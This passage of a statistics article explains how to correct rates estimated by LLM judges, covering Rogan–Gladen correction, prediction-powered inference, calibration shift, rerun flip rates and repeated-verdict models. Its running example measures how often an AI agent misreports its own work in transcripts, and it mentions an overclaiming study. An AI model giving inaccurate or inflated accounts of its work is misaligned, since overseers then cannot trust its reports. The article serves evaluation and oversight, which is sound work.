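Solving the first equation for $\theta$ gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

The numerator subtracts the rate of false positives the judge would produce if no transcript were positive, and dividing by the denominator undoes the shrinkage. For judge 1, the corrected rate is $(0.12 + 0.95 - 1)/0.80 = 8.75\%$. For judge 2, it is $(0.0704 + 0.99 - 1)/0.69$, which is also 8.75%. The corrected rates match, although the judges' verdicts still differ on many individual transcripts. The correction applies only to the total and does not identify which verdicts were wrong.

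When a judge chooses among more than two labels, a table of how often it gives each label to each true category replaces sensitivity and specificity, and the correction inverts that table. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that scored 1,000 papers on a six-step scale and tended to give middle scores. It put about 312 papers in "weak accept", although only 250 belonged there. The correction, using 200 labelled papers, reduced the estimate to about 265. A table with more categories has more entries to estimate, so rare categories need extra labelled examples or have to be merged.

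The formula becomes unreliable when the judge barely distinguishes true cases from non-cases. As *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains, the denominator is zero if the judge flags both equally often, because the observed rate is then the same whatever the true rate is. When the denominator is just above zero, the formula gives an answer but magnifies every error in its inputs. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) reports a J of 0.05 for a judge of code correctness, so an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of 20 points in the corrected rate.

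A judge that flags nothing is equally hard to correct. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges of AI agents that handle customer transactions, reports such a case and concludes that reweighting cannot recover the true rate when there are no flags to reweight. Where its judge did flag something, a reported defect rate of 10% implied a true rate of 29% to 56%. The paper treats that range as a rough illustration because the formula needs the judge's recall per conversational turn, but the study measured recall, at about 20%, per type of defect.

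The corrected rate can also be negative, which happens whenever the observed rate is lower than the estimated false-alarm rate, as it would be if judge 1 flagged 4% of a batch. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. On its film data, the estimate of specificity rested on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. Software usually cuts such results off at zero, but this hides useful information, since a negative estimate indicates that the true rate is very low or that the estimated error rates are wrong.

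### How uncertain the corrected rate is

So far the laboratory has known its judges' error rates exactly. With a calibration set of $m_1$ truly positive and $m_0$ truly negative outputs, it has only estimates of them. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate when $n$ outputs have verdicts and the calibration set is separate:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

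Suppose the laboratory calibrates judge 1 on 100 positive and 200 negative outputs.

| Source of uncertainty | Term in the numerator | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rate, from 1,000 transcripts | 0.000106 | 34% |
| Specificity, from 200 negatives | 0.000198 | 63% |
| Sensitivity, from 100 positives | 0.000010 | 3% |

The sum is 0.000313. Dividing it by $0.80^2$ and taking the square root gives a standard error of 2.2 points, so the 95% interval is about ±4.3 points, from 4.4% to 13.1%. The uncorrected 12% has a narrower interval of ±2.0 points, from 10% to 14%, but it does not contain the true rate.

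If the error rates were treated as known, the corrected rate would have an interval of ±2.5 points, which is far too narrow. *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) criticised COVID-19 antibody surveys for doing the same.

Errors in estimating specificity affect the corrected rate most because over 90% of the transcripts are negative, and any error in the false-alarm rate applies to all of them. The laboratory expects ten false alarms among 200 negatives. If it happened to see seven, the corrected rate would be 10.4%, and if it saw thirteen, 7.0%. Errors in estimating sensitivity matter much less. If judge 1 caught 80 of the 100 positives instead of the expected 85, the corrected rate would rise only to 9.3%. For a behaviour found in most outputs, sensitivity matters more.

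Collecting more verdicts helps only with the observed rate. With unlimited transcripts but the same calibration set, the interval would still be ±3.5 points.

#### A better interval for small calibration sets

The simple formula fails badly when the judge makes no mistakes on a small calibration set. If the judge labels all 30 negatives correctly, its estimated specificity is 1 and the formula assigns that estimate no uncertainty, even though a judge with a 5% false-alarm rate would also label all 30 correctly about one time in five.

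The interval that Lee and colleagues recommend avoids this by adding one imaginary correct verdict and one imaginary error to each group in the calibration set, the positives and the negatives. The 30 correct verdicts out of 30 then count as 31 out of 32. The method also adjusts the observed rate in a similar way and shifts the interval's centre slightly. For judge 1, with 100 positives and 200 negatives, the adjusted interval is 3.9% to 12.9%, close to the simple interval because this calibration set is fairly large. In 10,000 simulated evaluations at each of 21 true rates, the adjusted interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time. The uncorrected interval almost never did, except near the crossover.

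Resampling can replace the variance formula when outputs are related. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to estimate how often points from different reviewers of the same paper are similar. In calibration, the judge had a sensitivity of 61/70 and a specificity of 91/94. The researchers drew 10,000 new samples of 82 papers, drew new error rates for each sample, and then applied the correction. Resampling whole papers accounts for the resemblance between pairs from the same paper, which the variance formula ignores.

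#### Which outputs to label

Since specificity matters most here, the laboratory should spend most of its calibration budget on negatives. For accurate judges, Lee and colleagues derive the approximate rule

$$m_0 \approx \left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)\sqrt{\kappa}\; m_1, \qquad \kappa = \frac{1-q_0}{1-q_1}$$

where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the two error rates and has nothing to do with Cohen's kappa. The procedure starts with a pilot of perhaps ten positives and ten negatives, estimates $\kappa$ from it, and allocates the remaining labels accordingly. For judge 1 the rule asks for 4.2 negatives per positive. With 300 labels, that means 243 negatives and 57 positives and an interval of about ±4.1 points, compared with ±4.7 for an equal split.

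The choice is limited because nobody knows which outputs are positive before labelling them. The laboratory's 1,000 transcripts contain only about 87 positives, so a calibration set with 100 positives would need some from elsewhere.

#### Results on Chatbot Arena

Lee and colleagues tested the correction on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous answers from two models. They estimated each model's win rate, which is how often people preferred its answer to its opponent's, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. They used 10% of the human votes for calibration and checked the estimate against the remaining 90%, repeating this for 100 random splits. The uncorrected win rates of all six models were biased, and the correction moved the average bias close to zero. The 95% intervals contained the true rate in 95% to 99% of splits, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

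That width matters when ranking models. The next table shows how often each method put all six models in the right order.

| Judge | Calibration share | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

Without correction, Gemini-3-Flash never produced the right order. GPT-4.1 mostly did, and correcting with a small calibration set made its results worse because the noise it added outweighed the bias it removed.

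The same trade-off affects single rates. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, cites an older result from veterinary epidemiology that a corrected estimate can have a larger average error than the raw one. For judge 2, whose raw bias is only 1.7 points, whether correction reduces the error depends on the number of calibration labels. The uncorrected rate has a typical (root-mean-square) error of 1.89 points. The corrected rate has an error of 1.94 points with 50 positive and 100 negative labels, and 1.61 with twice as many. These figures don't justify reporting the raw rate, because the laboratory cannot know that judge 2's bias is small until it has the labels.

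### Prediction-powered inference

If the laboratory labels a random sample of its own transcripts, it can correct the rate without estimating sensitivity or specificity. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) measures the difference between the judge's rate and the human rate on that sample, then subtracts it from the judge's rate on the full set.

Suppose people label 300 of the 1,000 transcripts, chosen at random. They find misreporting in 30 (10%), while judge 1 flags 42 of the same transcripts (14%). Among the 700 without human labels, judge 1 flags 84 (12%). The calculation has three steps:

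1. Take the judge's rate on the unlabelled transcripts, 12%.
2. Compute the judge's excess on the labelled ones, 14% − 10% = 4 points.
3. Subtract the excess from the judge's rate, which gives 8%.

Another way to see it is to start from the human figure of 10%. Judge 1 flagged more of the labelled transcripts than of the others, which suggests that the random sample happened to contain unusually many positives. PPI lowers the human estimate by the full 2-point difference. Since judge 1 is unreliable, some of the difference may just be its own noise, so a smaller adjustment makes sense. The refined version, *PPI++*, multiplies the difference by a weight $\lambda$:

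$$\hat\theta = \bar Y_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\,\big(\hat p_{\text{unlabelled}} - \hat p_{\text{labelled}}\big)$$

Here $\bar Y_{\text{labelled}}$ is the human rate in the sample and each $\hat p$ is the judge's rate on the corresponding group of transcripts. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives ordinary PPI, and $\lambda = 0$ ignores the judge. The best $\lambda$ increases with the correlation between the judge's verdicts and human labels, and with the share of transcripts without human labels. For judge 1 it is about 0.42, which gives an estimate of 9.2%.

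*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives variances for all of these methods. For the laboratory, with 300 randomly chosen labels and 700 further verdicts, its formulas give these 95% intervals, in percentage points.

| Method | With judge 1 | With judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±3.2 | ±3.2 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±4.5 | ±3.9 |
| PPI | ±3.6 | ±2.8 |
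| PPI++ | ±2.6 | ±2.5 |

With either judge, Rogan–Gladen does worse than reporting the human rate without the verdicts. It uses the human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and ignores the share of the sample that people found positive, which is the most direct evidence in it. Chen and colleagues proved that when the outputs to label are chosen at random and there are many outputs, Rogan–Gladen has a larger variance than PPI unless the judge is perfect. They also showed that for yes-or-no labels, PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as any standard method can be in large samples.

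They then compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using a random 10% of the votes as labels. On average, the 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen, 35 to 44 with PPI and 27 to 30 with PPI++. The Rogan–Gladen intervals are too wide to be of much use for a win rate. Even the PPI++ intervals are wider than the labels alone would give, since 10% of these datasets is only 41 to 49 labels, and the usual formula for a proportion gives an interval of about 23 to 26 points from that many. The two judges' J was between 0.14 and 0.46, and their verdicts apparently added no precision.

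PPI++ needs a representative sample of labels. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends at least 30 random labels per condition and warns against reusing labels that helped to tune the judge. If someone reads the judge's mistakes and rewrites the prompt to avoid them, the judge will make fewer mistakes on those outputs than on the rest, and the correction will be too small. Perfect agreement between the judge and the labels on a small sample is also a problem for PPI, as it is for the simple Rogan–Gladen interval, because the method then finds no errors to correct. Arawjo suggests the same remedy for both, which is to add one imaginary false positive and one imaginary false negative.

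### When the calibration set differs from the outputs

The choice between the methods depends largely on where the labels came from. Rogan–Gladen requires that the judge's sensitivity and specificity be the same on the calibration set as on the outputs being evaluated. It does not require the true rate to be the same. In the notation of Lee and colleagues, where $\mathbb{P}$ is the distribution of evaluated outputs and $\mathbb{Q}$ that of calibration outputs, the correction remains valid when

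$$\Pr_{\mathbb P}(\hat Z \mid Z) = \Pr_{\mathbb Q}(\hat Z \mid Z) \quad\text{but}\quad \Pr_{\mathbb P}(Z) \neq \Pr_{\mathbb Q}(Z)$$

PPI fails when the share of positives in the calibration set differs from that in the data being measured. If the laboratory calibrated judge 1 on an old dataset that was half positive, the judge would flag 45% of it, 5 points fewer than the human labellers. PPI would therefore add 5 points to the laboratory's 12% and report 17%, nearly double the true rate. Rogan–Gladen would still give 8.75%, because it doesn't use the share of positives in the calibration set. Leaving out that information also makes it imprecise.

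*Causal Judge Evaluation* confirmed this even though it advocates a different method. When the share of positives in the calibration data was 30% or 70%, the paper's own method was off by 14 points in one direction or the other. Rogan–Gladen's average bias stayed below 0.7 points.

The Rogan–Gladen correction can be wrong if the judge's sensitivity or specificity differs between the calibration set and the real transcripts. If the laboratory builds its calibration set from obvious cases, judge 1 might label 99% of the negatives correctly, compared with 95% on real transcripts. The corrected rate is then $(0.12 + 0.99 - 1)/0.84 = 13.1\%$, which is further from the true rate than the uncorrected 12%, and nothing in the calculation reveals the error. The same can happen when the calibration outputs differ from the real ones in length, style or topic, or come from a different model. *On the limits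 and opportunities of AI reviewers* assumes that error rates measured on pairs involving AI reviewers carry over to pairs of human reviewers, and describes this assumption as plausible but untested.

If a known factor such as response length affects the judge's error rates, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating them separately for short and long responses, correcting the rate for each group and then combining the results. This works only for factors that someone has identified, and every extra group needs its own labels.

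How people pick outputs for labelling can produce the same failure within a single dataset. If someone checked 60 transcripts that judge 1 flagged and 60 that it did not, about 37 of the flagged ones would be true positives and 23 false alarms, while the unflagged ones would contain about one miss. Calculating sensitivity and specificity directly from this sample would give 0.98 and 0.72, and a corrected rate of about −23%. Half of the sample was flagged, compared with 12% of all transcripts, so false alarms are heavily overrepresented among the actual negatives.

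These labels can be used with a different formula. They show that about 62% of flagged and 1.5% of unflagged transcripts are positive. Weighting these shares by group size gives $0.12 \times 0.62 + 0.88 \times 0.015 \approx 8.8\%$, which matches the true rate apart from rounding. The calculation assumes that the labelled transcripts are a random sample within each group. It would fail on a new dataset with a different true rate, because precision would change.

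| Calibration labels | Rogan–Gladen | PPI and PPI++ |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the evaluated outputs | valid, but imprecise | valid |
| Extra positives or negatives, with unchanged sensitivity and specificity | valid | biased |
| Outputs that are easier or harder to judge than the evaluated ones | biased | biased in general |
| Sample chosen by verdict | biased unless reweighted | biased unless reweighted |

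Reusing labels from one system to correct the rate of another saves work, but it assumes that the judge has the same error rates on both. Fiedler shows that PPI++ does not remove this assumption. For PPI++ to be unbiased with labels from another system, its weight $\lambda$ must equal $1/J$, which makes it the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Any mismatch in error rates is then divided by $J$. With real judges, the mismatch can be large enough to reverse a comparison between two systems. Fresh labels from each system's own outputs avoid the assumption.

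### How many labels a judge can save

Human labels are necessary for any of these corrections, so the practical benefit of a judge is how many of them it saves. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved an upper limit. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between verdicts and human labels. Even with unlimited verdicts, no unbiased method can make the labels worth more than

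$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

times their number. The result applies to yes-or-no labels on randomly chosen outputs and to methods that use only the labels and verdicts, without modelling the content of the outputs. For yes-or-no labels, the squared correlation is

$$\rho^2 = \frac{J^2\,\theta(1-\theta)}{p(1-p)}$$

This is 0.48 for judge 1 and 0.58 for judge 2, so the judges could multiply the value of the laboratory's labels by at most 1.9 and 2.4, respectively. Judge 2 has the lower J but the higher correlation because it raises few false alarms, which matters more when positives are rare.

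The paper's main theorem is about evaluating frontier models, where the judge may be no better than the model under test. Suppose the judge agrees with the human labels at least half of the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task. Then $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5, and using the judge saves at most half of the human labels.

A trivial judge illustrates the condition. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, a judge that marks every answer as correct agrees with the human labels 90% of the time but provides no information. A real judge with 90% agreement does provide some information, but the theorem limits how much.

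The theorem does not apply to judges that are more accurate than the model they evaluate. Such judges are plausible when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. The theorem also does not cover the laboratory's judges. If an accurate report counts as a success, the agent succeeds in 91.25% of transcripts, and judge 1 agrees with the human labels in 94.1%. For cases like this, Dorner and colleagues prove a looser limit for PPI of $2/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the ratio of the judge's mistakes to the evaluated model's.

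In their experiments on MMLU and the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench, the best possible factor stayed below two in almost every case, often by a wide margin. The exception was when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2 7B. These judges date from 2023 and 2024. Current models are far more accurate, but the limit depends on the judge's accuracy relative to the evaluated model, and the evaluated models have improved too.

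A finite number of outputs lowers the gain further. Arawjo gives the effective number of labels as

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N_{\text{lab}}}{1-\rho^2\left(1-N_{\text{lab}}/N\right)}$$

where $N_{\text{lab}}$ of the $N$ outputs have human labels. The laboratory's 300 labels are worth about 454 with judge 1 and 506 with judge 2. This is a real saving, but the laboratory still needs hundreds of labels.

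### Constrained likelihood methods

When labels are scarce, ruling out implausible error rates can reduce noise. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the true rate, the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate together by finding the values that best explain the labels and verdicts. They restrict each error rate to its 75% credible interval, calculated from the labelled outputs. For example, if judge 1 raised ten false alarms on 200 negatives, the method would consider only false-alarm rates between roughly 4% and 7%.

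Bounds that exclude the true error rate introduce a bias that more data cannot remove while the bounds stay fixed. Bounds set from the labels can tighten as labels accumulate, although a 75% interval will still miss the true error rate fairly often. Shen and colleagues also find that when failures are rare, an error in the false-alarm rate causes more bias than an error in sensitivity. At the laboratory's true failure rate, a one-point error in the false-alarm rate causes about ten times as much bias as a one-point error in sensitivity.

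On datasets of toxic comments and unsafe responses, the method lowered mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. Variance is roughly proportional to one over the number of labels, so a 9% reduction is equivalent to having about 10% more labels. A version that groups outputs by the judge's confidence and estimates error rates for each group lowered mean squared error by up to about 30%, equivalent to roughly 40% more labels. The gains were largest when labels were few. The theory covers only fixed bounds, so only these experiments support using bounds set from the same labels.

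Latent-class models estimate error rates from repeated or multiple verdicts without human labels, but they require strong assumptions about how the judges' errors are related.

### When labelling directly is better

A laboratory with a fixed number of human labels can use them to calibrate a judge or simply report the share of labelled outputs that are positive. Lee and colleagues worked out when calibration with the Rogan–Gladen correction has the smaller variance, assuming unlimited judge verdicts and randomly drawn calibration labels. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% for there to be any true rate at which calibration has the smaller variance. At 90%, it does so only for true rates between about 17% and 83%, and at 95%, between about 6% and 94%. The correction is therefore least useful for rare behaviours, whose rates raw judge verdicts exaggerate most.

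None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough to beat direct labelling, although Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. On AlpacaEval, where the judges agree more closely with human preferences, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. In the laboratory's case, Judge 1 narrowly fails to beat direct labelling. With 300 random labels and unlimited verdicts, Rogan–Gladen would give ±3.3 points, compared with ±3.2 for the labels alone.

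PPI++ is safer than PPI because it can give a poor judge almost no weight. In theory, with the best possible weight, it is never worse than using the labels alone, but in practice the weight has to be estimated. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that with a finite number of labels, PPI++ beats the labels alone only if the correlation between verdicts and labels exceeds a threshold that depends on the number of labels. Below that threshold, including the judge makes the estimate worse.

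For planning, Arawjo suggests aiming for a $\rho^2$ of at least 0.4, where simulations showed an average gain equivalent to 57% more labels. Below 0.2, Arawjo advises either improving the judge and testing it on new data, or dropping its verdicts and analysing the human labels alone. Both of the laboratory's judges meet the 0.4 threshold. With 300 randomly sampled labels, PPI++ is the best choice for either judge, and using the judge's verdicts narrows the interval from ±3.2 points to about ±2.5.

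## Judging the same outputs again with the same judge

LLM verdicts cost far less than human labels, so researchers often run the judge several times on each output and average the verdicts or take a majority vote. Repeated judging reduces only the random part of the judge's errors, and experiments suggest that the systematic part is usually larger.

### Flipped verdicts and steady rates

In a second run, the overall rate often stays the same even though some outputs get different verdicts. Suppose judge 1's verdict never changes between runs for 885 of the laboratory's 1,000 transcripts but sometimes changes for the other 115.

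| Transcripts | Number | Chance of a positive verdict | Expected positives, one run | Expected positives, majority of 11 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent misreported | 62 | 100% | 62 | 62 |
| Agent misreported | 15 | 80% | 12 | 15 |
| Agent misreported | 10 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Agent reported accurately | 26 | 100% | 26 | 26 |
| Agent reported accurately | 100 | 20% | 20 | 1 |
| Agent reported accurately | 787 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
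| Total | 1,000 | | 120 | 104 |

One run gives 120 positives on average, and the sensitivity and specificity are still 0.85 and 0.95. In a second run, each wavering transcript has a 32% chance of a different verdict (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), so about 37 verdicts change. If 20 of them go from positive to negative and 17 go the other way, the second run has 117 positives. The *flip rate* is the share of items whose verdict changes when the same judge configuration runs again. Here it is 3.7%, but the observed rate only falls from 12.0% to 11.7%.

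Flips mostly cancel because both runs draw on the same probabilities, which makes a change in either direction equally likely. With a flip rate of $f$ and $N$ items, the difference between the two observed rates has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{f}{N}}$$

That is 0.6 points for 1,000 transcripts and 1.9 points for 100.

*Behind Aggregate Scores* reports three identical runs in which GPT-4.1, at temperature 0 and with a fixed model version, compared answers by GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to 500 prompts. GPT-4.1 mini scored 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100, yet on average 21.2% of prompts changed between a win, a loss and a tie from one run to another. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards o3-mini. A difference of about a point can still change a model's rank on a crowded leaderboard. The three runs placed GPT-4.1 mini 11th, 7th and 11th out of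 28 models.

Verdicts are more likely to change on a rerun when the call is close. In the same experiment, 43.4% of exact ties changed, compared with about 5% of the prompts with the clearest winners. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found the same pattern with Jev, a judge that returns a probability. Jev marked a set of chemistry answers five times, and 2.9% of its verdicts changed at least once, all in cases where its average probability was within 0.1 of 0.5. The standard deviation of its accuracy across the five runs was 0.36 points.

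Flip rates from different studies are hard to compare because the definitions vary. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) defines the flip rate as the average share of runs that disagree with an item's majority verdict, which is 2.3% for judge 1. The share of items whose verdict changes at least once would be about 10% after ten runs and would rise with more runs.

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee identical verdicts

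*Temperature* controls how randomly a model picks each next token. At temperature 0, the model always picks the token with the highest score, so the verdicts would be the same in every run if the scores were exactly the same.

In practice the scores differ slightly, because computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server usually processes several users' requests together, and the makeup of the batch can change the order of additions. The effect on a token's score is tiny, but if two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one scores higher, and one different word early in the judge's reasoning can lead to a different verdict.

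*Pinned and Still Unstable* lists two more possible causes on hosted services. The hardware may differ between runs, and in models that use only some of their sub-networks for each token, other users' requests may affect which ones are used. The paper did not test which of these causes mattered. *LLM-judge output parsing*, from the documentation of the medical-imaging benchmark MedVision, reports that verdicts changed even on identical hardware. It advises researchers to keep the saved verdicts as the record, since a new run will not reproduce them.

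Judges differ widely in how often they change their verdicts when they judge the same outputs again. *Pinned and Still Unstable* ran four judges ten times each at temperature 0. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 user prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped on 0.13% of verdicts, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 4.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 5% to 10%. Gemini ranked the same models at the top every time, although some adjacent models in the middle of the ranking swapped places. The two Sonnet judges changed their top three or top five in about half of the pairs of runs.

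The flip rate also depends on the form of the reply. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, prompts that asked GPT-4.1 to reason before its verdict had flip rates of 17.7% to 21.2%, compared with 2.0% to 7.0% for prompts that asked only for the label. This is probably because a longer reply has more places where two runs can diverge. One judge model can therefore have several flip rates, so each configuration needs its own repeat run.

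Anyone who measures repeatability has to switch off response caching, as *Reliability without Validity* did. Otherwise the software may return a stored reply, which makes the judge look perfectly stable.

### Three repeat experiments

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open models as judges, three times each, with sampling on. They measured agreement between runs with *Krippendorff's alpha*, which corrects for chance agreement, like Cohen's kappa, but works with any number of labellers. By convention, an alpha of 0.8 counts as good. On SummaC, the judges decided whether a summary was consistent with its source article. On MT-Bench, they picked the better of two conversations. The last three columns show balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) on SummaC.

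| Judge | Alpha, MT-Bench | Alpha, SummaC | Single run (mean ± SD) | Majority of three | Sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 59.1% ± 2.1 | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 69.8% ± 0.5 | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.56 | 0.79 | 79.4% ± 0.3 | 80.6% | 79.2% |

DeepSeek-R1's alpha of 0.63 is well below the conventional threshold, but its accuracy barely changed between runs. Taking the majority verdict from three runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points. Haldar and Hockenmaier also conclude that switching off sampling makes judges worse, but the evidence is weak because the losses of 0.2 to 0.7 points are no larger than the variation between runs.

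Yagubyan asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini to choose between two answers on 29 tasks, 50 times per task at temperature 1. The mean flip rate was 13.6%, but the medians were 4% and 6%. The verdict never changed on around a third of the tasks, while 28% had flip rates above 20%. At temperature 0, the mean flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

These figures probably overstate how much verdicts change when a researcher simply reruns a judge. Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality, so many comparisons were close. The order of the two answers also varied at random between trials, so a judge that tends to prefer the first answer would change its verdict on close pairs even if it were deterministic.

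Yagubyan then calculated how many trials are needed to match the majority verdict of all 50. A single trial matched it 86.6% of the time. Reaching 90% took 3 trials and reaching 95% took 11, but for the less stable half of the tasks, reaching 90% took 15. The paper counts mismatches as incorrect outcomes, but its reference is the judge's own majority verdict, not a human label.

Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, tested the judge used in a benchmark of 39 models for the German public sector. GPT-4o mini scored 200 outputs per task ten times, at temperature 0 and with a fixed random seed. The ten scores for each output had an average standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 95% intervals for the mean score were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, depending on the metric. These intervals are narrow enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but about as wide as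 the typical gap between neighbours in the ranking. An output's score varied two to four times as much across different judge models as across repeated runs of the same judge.

### How much ten verdicts are worth

Repeated verdicts from the same judge are not independent, because a judge that misreads an output once will probably misread it again. Averaging ten of them therefore reduces the variance less than averaging ten independent measurements, which would cut it to a tenth. Zhang and Martinez (2025) measured how strong this dependence is in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*. In their study at Google, seven open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters judged whether a response agreed with a reference answer. Each model rated 250 items ten times under each of three prompts at temperature 0.7, for a total of 52,500 judgments.

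The items came from a benchmark with human labels. About half of the 150 responses in the balanced split were correct, compared with about a quarter of the 100 in the harder split. The first prompt was the benchmark's own, the second also asked for a difficulty rating, and the third withheld the reference answer, so the judge had to solve the problem itself.

The *intraclass correlation*, $\rho$, measures how strongly repeated verdicts on the same item resemble each other, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). Zhang and Martinez calculated it separately for correct and incorrect responses. If they had pooled the two groups, a judge that simply told them apart would also have produced a high correlation.

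The value of repeats follows from $\rho$. Suppose each verdict has variance $\sigma^2$. The variance of the sum of $N$ verdicts contains $N$ variances and $N(N-1)$ covariances of $\rho\sigma^2$ each. Dividing by $N^2$ gives the variance of the average:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar R) = \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\big[1+(N-1)\rho\big]$$

An average of $N_{\text{eff}}$ independent verdicts would have variance $\sigma^2/N_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives the number of effective ratings:

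$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

On the balanced split, $\rho$ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. As $N$ grows, $N_{\text{eff}}$ approaches $1/\rho$, which is 2 when $\rho$ is 0.50 and about 1.08 when it is 0.93. The next table gives the results for the benchmark's own prompt.

| Judge | $\rho$ | Effective ratings from 3 | From 10 | Ceiling ($1/\rho$) |
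|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.81 | 1.99 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.71 | 1.24 | 1.35 | 1.41 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.72 | 1.23 | 1.34 | 1.39 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.80 | 1.15 | 1.21 | 1.24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.81 | 1.14 | 1.20 | 1.23 |
| gemma-4-26B | 0.88 | 1.09 | 1.12 | 1.14 |
| gemma-3-1b | 0.89 | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.13 |

A high $\rho$ means that the judge is repeatable, so asking it again adds little. Repeats are most useful for an erratic judge such as Qwen3-1.7B, and even then three runs give most of the benefit. The correlation shows no clear relation to model size. Treating ten repeat ratings as ten independent observations makes standard errors too small by a median factor of about 2.7 across all judges, prompts and both splits.

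The ceilings are extrapolations because Zhang and Martinez never collected more than ten ratings per item. On the harder split, some judges were more erratic and the ceiling reached 3.13. The study covers only one kind of task and no proprietary models, so its exact values may not apply to other tasks or models. Strong dependence also occurs outside small open models. In the overclaiming study, all eight of Claude Opus 4.8's verdicts matched on 91.1% of the incomplete runs.

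### Estimating error rates without human labels

Zhang and Martinez also examined whether repeated verdicts alone can show a judge's error rates. If judge 1's verdicts were independent, ten runs would give each truly positive transcript about 8.5 positive verdicts and each truly negative one about 0.5. The counts would form two clusters, whose positions would give the sensitivity and false-alarm rate and whose sizes would give the true rate.

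This is the idea behind a *latent-class model*, which treats the true label as a hidden class and estimates everything from the counts. In its simplest form, the number of positive verdicts $k$ follows a mixture of two binomial distributions:

$$k \sim \theta\,\text{Bin}(N, q_1) + (1-\theta)\,\text{Bin}(N, 1-q_0)$$

As before, $\theta$ is the true rate, $q_1$ the sensitivity and $q_0$ the specificity. The binomial model assumes that verdicts on items with the same true label are independent, and it fails badly when they are not. Suppose judge 1 gave the same verdicts in all ten runs, so that 120 transcripts had ten positive verdicts and 880 had none. Fitting the model would then give $\theta = 12\%$ and $q_1 = q_0 = 100\%$, which would mean that the judge never makes a mistake.

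The binomial model also underestimated the total error rate (false acceptances plus false rejections) of real judges. It did so in all 42 settings (seven models, three prompts and two splits), by a median of 31 points. Its 95% intervals for the false-alarm rate never contained the value calculated from human labels.

Zhang and Martinez therefore proposed a *beta-binomial* model, in which each item has its own probability of a positive verdict. These probabilities vary around $q_1$ for truly positive items and around $1-q_0$ for truly negative ones, and $\rho$ determines how widely they vary. The four unknowns are $\theta$, $q_1$, $q_0$ and $\rho$.

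Four ratings per item are not always enough to determine the four unknowns. The number of positive ratings has five possible values, whose probabilities must add up to 1. This leaves four free numbers for four unknowns, but the equations can still have two solutions. Zhang and Martinez give an example in which a true rate of 50% with $\rho = 0.50$ produces exactly the same distribution of counts as a true rate of 25% with $\rho = 0.71$ and different error rates. With five or more ratings, the solution is unique for almost all values of the unknowns, provided the judge flags truly positive items more often than truly negative ones. Without that condition, swapping the two classes gives a second solution.

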